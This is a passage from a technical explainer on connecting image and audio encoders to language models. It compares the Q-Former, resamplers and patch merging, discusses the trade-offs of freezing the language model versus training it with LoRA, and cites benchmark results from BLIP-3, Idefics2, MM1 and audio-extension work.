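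The encoder probe gets the corner right and the connector probe gets it wrong on at least 53 pictures in 100. The Q-Former has probably dropped the location, so the developer could train it on data that mention locations.

The brand name already seems to be missing from the encoder's vectors. A failed probe is weak evidence, so the developer should try a stronger probe and larger images before replacing the encoder.

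For the last question, the probes identify the breed, and the caption names the breed but not the country. The language model answers only 54% correctly even when given the breed, so a better connector could help little. The developer would need a different language model or a way to supply the missing fact as text.

Replacing the picture with text has helped researchers find the source of errors. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) asked three models about scatter plots. Probes could read the position of every point from the encoders with 100% accuracy, but two of the models often listed wrong coordinates. Giving them the correct coordinates as text improved their answers substantially. The same kind of list made all three models worse on questions about overall patterns, such as correlations and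 clusters. A low score with text can therefore mean that the text is a poor substitute for the picture rather than that the language model lacks the ability.

### When the parts can be tested separately

These tests can be reused because the encoder and language model are frozen. An encoder probe stays valid for every connector trained on that encoder, and the caption test depends only on the language model and the text. If someone later fine-tunes either model or adds LoRA to it, the test results for that model no longer hold.

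The probe must also take its input from the same encoder layer as the connector, with the same image size and preprocessing. Feng and colleagues' best result came from block 7, so it doesn't describe the vectors that leave the encoder. The probes before and after the connector should be about equally powerful, and the developer should test them on new pictures. Retraining each probe on shuffled labels, as Chandhok and colleagues did, shows whether it could have learned the task without information from the vectors. In InstructBLIP, the connector probe needs the exact prompt the full system receives.

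The image or sound must also have no other route to the answer, such as the transcript in DeSTA2.5-Audio.

Even then, good scores for the parts don't guarantee a good score for the whole, because the caption test uses words and the full system uses visual tokens. Zhang found a similar gap between two steps of a single task. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly named a marked shape about 82% of the time and always found the letter next to a named shape. If the model had combined the two steps, it should have matched the shapes about 82% of the time, but it did so only 63% of the time.

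## xGen-MM and the move away from frozen language models

A developer can test the parts of BLIP-2 separately because its encoder and language model are frozen. Many later developers gave up part of this advantage for higher scores. Salesforce did so in BLIP-2's successor, xGen-MM (also called BLIP-3), where the image encoder is still frozen but the language model is trained together with the connector.

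### From the Q-Former to a resampler

In *BLIP-3*, Xue, Shu and colleagues (2024) replaced the Q-Former because they thought its intricate architecture and three training tasks made it harder to train at larger scale. They also wanted a model that accepts several images mixed with text, whereas BLIP-2 accepts one image. Their new connector is a perceiver resampler, the type of query transformer that Flamingo uses. It doesn't process text or have a separate first training stage, and the only training loss is the usual next-token loss on text.

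The encoder is SigLIP and the language model comes from Microsoft's Phi-3 family. The two versions of xGen-MM have about 4 and 14 billion weights. Training has four stages:

| Stage | Data | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, base resolution | About 100 billion tokens from captioned images and from documents that mix images with text | 384 × 384 pixels |
| Pre-training, high resolution | A similar mixture with more pictures of printed text | Up to 12 tiles and a small copy of the whole image |
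| Instruction tuning, single images | 3 million samples, some of them text only | As in the second stage |
| Instruction tuning, several images | Samples with one or more images | As in the second stage |

According to Xue and colleagues, the encoder stays frozen during training and all the other weights change.

The resampler processes each tile separately. SigLIP produces 729 vectors per tile, and in the version that Xue and colleagues used to compare connectors, 128 queries reduce these to 128 visual tokens. A large image with 13 tiles (counting the small copy) therefore gives 1,664 tokens. Inspection is a little easier than in BLIP-2 because a researcher knows which tile each query output came from, though not where in the tile. Xue and colleagues also tried condensing all the tiles together into one fixed set of tokens, but this version was worse at reading text.

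xGen-MM also tested InstructBLIP's main idea, giving the resampler the user's instruction. This made no significant difference, although it had added up to 15 points in InstructBLIP. With far more visual tokens, it may matter less which information the connector extracts for each question. A language model that is trained rather than frozen may also learn to find the relevant information in tokens that don't depend on the question.

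The paper's main ablations vary the data, encoder, resolution and connector, but none freezes the language model. The case for training it therefore depends on other experiments.

### How much accuracy freezing costs

Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues at Hugging Face ran such an experiment while developing Idefics2 (*What matters when building vision-language models?*, 2024). They compared putting visual tokens in the language model's input with inserting cross-attention layers into the language model, as in Flamingo. They tested each design with both the encoder and the language model frozen, and again with LoRA added to both. The score is an average over four benchmarks, with four worked examples in each prompt.

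| How image information enters | Encoder and language model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 729 visual tokens per image | Frozen | 51.8 |
| 64 visual tokens from a resampler | Frozen | 60.3 |
| Cross-attention layers | Frozen | 66.7 |
| Cross-attention layers | LoRA | 67.3 |
| 64 visual tokens from a resampler | LoRA | 69.5 |

LoRA raised the score by 9.2 points when the image entered as visual tokens, but by only 0.6 points with cross-attention. (The paper's text gives the first gain as 12.9 points, which doesn't match its table.) Freezing therefore lowers the score mainly when the connector can influence the language model only through its input. Cross-attention layers affect the language model at many depths, so changing the model's own weights helps less. They also contain many more trainable weights, which may account for some of their lead in the frozen comparison.

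LoRA changed the encoder as well as the language model, so some of the 9.2-point improvement may come from better image vectors.

In the earlier experiments with *Frozen* and Flamingo, training the language model lowered the scores. The training method probably explains the difference. Laurençon and colleagues also tried training all the weights in the design with visual tokens, but the loss diverged, even at much lower learning rates. LoRA, which restricts how far each layer can change, made training stable. Full training can work too, since Apple trained every weight of its MM1 models during pre-training, on about 400 billion tokens.

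### Learned queries or neighbouring patches

The MM1 and xGen-MM teams also had to decide whether to keep learned queries. *MM1* (McKinzie, Gan and colleagues, 2024) compared average pooling, attention pooling with learned queries, and the convolutional connector from *Honeybee*. It found that image resolution and the number of visual tokens mattered most, while the type of connector had little effect. After instruction tuning, all three connectors scored about the same with 144 tokens and 336-by-336-pixel images.

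Xue and colleagues compared their resampler with a small network that pools neighbouring patches. The resampler scored higher on general questions (63.1 against 61.7) and on science and mathematics (43.4 against 41.8), but lower on reading text (70.4 against 72.2) and slightly lower on tests of hallucination (62.2 against 62.7). They chose the resampler because it produces fewer tokens, which matters when a prompt contains several images.

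*LLaVA-UHD v4* (Fang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares a resampler with a simpler connector, a network that joins the vectors of neighbouring patches and converts each group into one token. The simpler connector scored higher on average across eight benchmarks, with the same encoder, language model, training recipe and number of visual tokens.

| Reduction in tokens | Training samples | Resampler | Merging neighbours | Difference |
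|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4 million | 65.51 | 69.10 | 3.59 |
| 4 times | 8 million | 64.80 | 71.73 | 6.93 |
| 16 times | 4 million | 65.87 | 66.64 | 0.77 |
| 16 times | 8 million | 67.66 | 68.84 | 1.18 |
| 16 times | 16 million | 70.39 | 70.81 | 0.42 |

Fang and colleagues explain that merging neighbours preserves the layout of the image, whereas a resampler has to learn it. The resampler probably doesn't lack capacity, because it has more weights at the lower compression, where it loses by most. They add that the gap narrows with more data, but that holds only for the step from 8 to 16 million samples at the higher compression. At the lower compression, doubling the data nearly doubled the gap, and the resampler's score fell. Something other than too little data must have held it back there, perhaps the difficulty of training many queries at once.

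The results conflict most when the language model is frozen. In Laurençon and colleagues' experiment, adding a resampler raised the score by 8.5 points. Shen and colleagues also froze both the encoder and the language model, but their resamplers did badly on questions as well as captions. On COCO-QA, which asks about objects, numbers, colours and locations, the resamplers with 32 and 64 queries scored 17.7% and 17.2%, while the two-layer per-patch connector scored 33.5%.

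The form of the tests may explain part of this conflict. Laurençon and colleagues put four examples in each prompt, so the language model received five images. These would take up 320 positions with a resampler and 5 × 729 = 3,645 without one, and a frozen language model may struggle with so many unfamiliar vectors. In their main tests, Shen and colleagues asked about one image at a time. Their encoder was DINOv2, which probably left the resampler with more to learn about matching images to text.

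The choice of connector makes little difference to the average score when there is plenty of training and strong compression. Connectors that keep the layout of the image usually do better when there is less training, as average pooling did in the DeCo experiments.

### What a developer gives up by training the language model

Training the language model removes the guarantee that it will respond to text-only input exactly as it did before. A developer who tested Phi-3 for refusals, factual errors and bias before building xGen-MM would have to repeat those tests on the finished system and again after any further training.

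With a frozen model, one set of text-only tests covers every system that uses it. Sharing the model also saves memory. Suppose a developer offers separate systems for images, sound and video, all based on a language model with 14 billion weights. At 2 bytes per weight, three separately trained copies need 84 GB. One shared copy needs 28 GB, and three connectors with as many trained weights as the largest BLIP-2 add less than 1 GB.

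Training the language model also makes it harder to tell which part caused a change. If BLIP-2 starts naming the colour of the ball correctly after its connector is retrained, the new visual tokens must be the reason. In xGen-MM, the visual tokens may have improved, or the language model may have learned to use the same information better.

### Mixing text into the training data

Developers who train the language model can reply that its answers only need to be as good as before, not identical. They try to maintain that quality by including ordinary text in the training data.

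In *Symbiotic Architecture for Post-Hoc Audio Extension of Frozen Language Models*, Kubo, Sun and Tang (2026) of Sakana AI measured what can happen without such text. They used LoRA to train a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights on audio tasks alone. Speech recognition made up 90% of the training mixture.

| Text-only test | Original model | After audio training |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 47.3% | 38.2% |
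| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 57.8% | 2.0% |

This is close to a worst case, because the model is small and the tasks are narrow. The fall to 2.0% may also come from the model learning, as SALMONN may have, to give short answers or transcripts whatever the user asks, rather than from losing its ability to do mathematics.

McKinzie and colleagues tested the remedy by training versions of MM1 with different proportions of text-only data and measuring their average score on eight text-only tasks. Adding text-only data raised this score whether the image data consisted of captions or documents that mix images with text. With captions, it also helped the model learn from examples in the prompt, but with mixed documents it slightly lowered scores on images. They settled on about one part text-only data to ten parts image data, which they say kept text ability at a comparable level. The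 final mixture was 10% text-only data, or about 40 billion of the 400 billion tokens.

That is good evidence that a developer can train the language model without the collapse that Kubo and colleagues saw. But an average score can stay the same while many answers change, for example if training corrects five answers in a hundred and spoils five others. MM1's eight text tasks test knowledge, reading and common sense, not whether the model still refuses harmful requests. A developer who cares about refusals would need to measure them separately and might need to include examples of them in the training text.

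A capable developer can still lose text ability, as Qwen2.5-Omni's 9-point drop on general knowledge and reasoning shows.

### Designs that keep the original weights

Some developers keep the language model's original weights but give the image or sound more influence than visual tokens at the input would have.

To add image input to Llama 3, for example, Meta trained an image encoder and cross-attention adapter layers but kept the language model frozen, whereas xGen-MM trains the language model and freezes the image encoder. As in Flamingo, the language model's text-only behavior is guaranteed to stay the same if the software skips the added layers when there is no image.

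Xue and colleagues' benchmark results suggest that a model with a frozen language model can compete with one whose language model was trained. Over twelve benchmarks, Llama 3.2 Vision, which has 11 billion weights and kept its language model frozen, averaged 60.8, and the larger xGen-MM averaged 62.0. xGen-MM's lead comes entirely from TextVQA, where it scored 79.0 against Llama's 54.1. On the other eleven, Llama averaged 61.4 and xGen-MM 60.4. Llama did better on OCRBench, which also tests reading, so its low TextVQA score may have more to do with how it phrases its answers than with how well it reads. The two models differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of freezing.

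Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal has separate LoRA matrices for each modality. For a layer with original weights $W$, the idea is

$$\text{text: } W \qquad \text{image: } W + B_{\text{image}}A_{\text{image}} \qquad \text{sound: } W + B_{\text{sound}}A_{\text{sound}}$$

When the software leaves out both additions, a text-only input passes through the original model. Kubo and colleagues could likewise have avoided the losses in their LoRA model by switching LoRA off for text.

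*PAL* (Alex, Suharitdamrong and colleagues, 2026) changes how the language model's attention handles audio vectors. Its method, LAL, uses a small network to convert the audio vectors separately for each layer. The text tokens attend to them as keys and values, but the audio vectors produce no queries and skip the feed-forward layers. With 300 audio vectors and 50 text tokens, a layer compares 350 × 50 = 17,500 pairs instead of 350 × 350 = 122,500. LAL cut memory use by up to about 60% and scored 63.2% on the audio benchmark MMAU, against 62.9% for the usual method.

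LAL's main purpose is efficiency. Alex and colleagues trained the language model as well in their main experiments. They report little loss in performance when they froze its feed-forward layers, but freezing those layers alone wouldn't preserve text-only answers, because the attention layers also process text.

Kubo and colleagues went further and left all of the language model's weights unchanged. A language model normally stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a *key-value cache*, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. Their connector, the *injector*, writes keys $\tilde{k}_j$ and values $\tilde{v}_j$ for the sound straight into this cache, with a separate set for every layer. Leaving out the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$, a text position with query $q$ then receives

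$$\frac{\sum_{\text{sound}} e^{q \cdot \tilde{k}_j}\,\tilde{v}_j + \sum_{\text{text}} e^{q \cdot k_j}\,v_j}{\sum_{\text{sound}} e^{q \cdot \tilde{k}_j} + \sum_{\text{text}} e^{q \cdot k_j}}$$

Without a recording, the sums over sound are empty and the original calculation remains.

The formula also shows why the injected keys need a suitable length. Suppose 20 text positions each have a score of 5, and 50 sound positions have scores near zero because their keys are too short. The sound positions then get 50 / (50 + 20 × 148) = 1.7% of the attention, and the injector receives almost no training signal. If the sound positions also scored 5, they would get 71%. Kubo and colleagues therefore start the injected keys and values at about the same scale as Qwen3's own.

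They compared the injector with two systems that use the same audio encoder and Qwen3 model. One has a simple connector at the input of the frozen language model, and the other has the same connector and adds LoRA to the language model. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Task | Frozen, simple connector | Frozen, injector | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing clear speech | 2.33 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
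| Transcribing harder speech | 4.25 | 3.91 | 4.01 |
| Questions about sounds | 62.6 | 47.1 | 45.4 |
| Recognizing the place (such as a street) from its sound | 52.9 | 41.7 | 32.7 |

On these speech tests, the injector made slightly fewer errors than the fine-tuned model. On questions about sounds, it closed 90% of the gap between the simple connector and LoRA. On recognizing places, it closed only 55% of the gap and made 9 more errors per hundred recordings than LoRA. It processed one set of recordings in 157 seconds, while the LoRA model took 200.

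Kubo and colleagues take the simple connector's high error rates as a sign that changing only the input gives limited control over a frozen model. Laurençon and colleagues' results are consistent with this. However, the injector has about 200 million weights and the simple connector about 8 million, so size may explain part of the difference. A large Q-Former at the input would make a fairer comparison. The language model is also very small, and the results may not hold for larger ones.

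The injector is harder for a researcher to inspect than a Q-Former. Sound enters at every layer, so no single short list of vectors contains everything the language model receives. The language model also computes no vectors of its own at the sound positions, so a researcher can't apply the logit lens or LatentLens there in the usual way.

### Where learned queries and frozen models remain

Several open vision-language models from 2024, including xGen-MM, Idefics2 and MiniCPM-V 2.6, have query transformers. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) reports that 64 visual tokens were enough for most tasks in Idefics2, except those that involve reading a lot of text. MiniCPM-V 2.6 also uses 64 queries, but adds information about each patch's position in the image. By 2026, *LLaVA-UHD v4*, which three MiniCPM-V researchers worked on, had found that merging neighbouring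 patches worked better.

Recent general-purpose vision models may not be built from a text-only model whose behaviour a developer could promise to preserve. *ASTERISM* (2026), for example, describes Qwen3.5-9B as having early-fusion pre-training, in which a model learns from images and text together. When the *ASTERISM* researchers trained this and two other models further, they froze the image encoder and the connector and updated the language model. In BLIP-2, Li and colleagues had trained the connector and frozen the language model.

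Both older choices are more common in audio systems. Alex and colleagues write that most audio language models still place the outputs of a small network or a Q-Former before the text. AzeroS and ALARM also keep their language models frozen. Some developers are removing other parts instead. According to Kubo and colleagues, Google's Gemma 4 has no audio encoder and maps the audio signal to the language model's input with a single affine layer.

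Researchers also use frozen language models to compare image encoders. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) connects three encoders to each of two frozen language models and trains only a small network between them, so differences in the scores are easier to trace to the encoders. SigLIP was the best of the three at matching images with text without further training, but the worst at supplying a language model with visual information. The ranking was the same with both language models.
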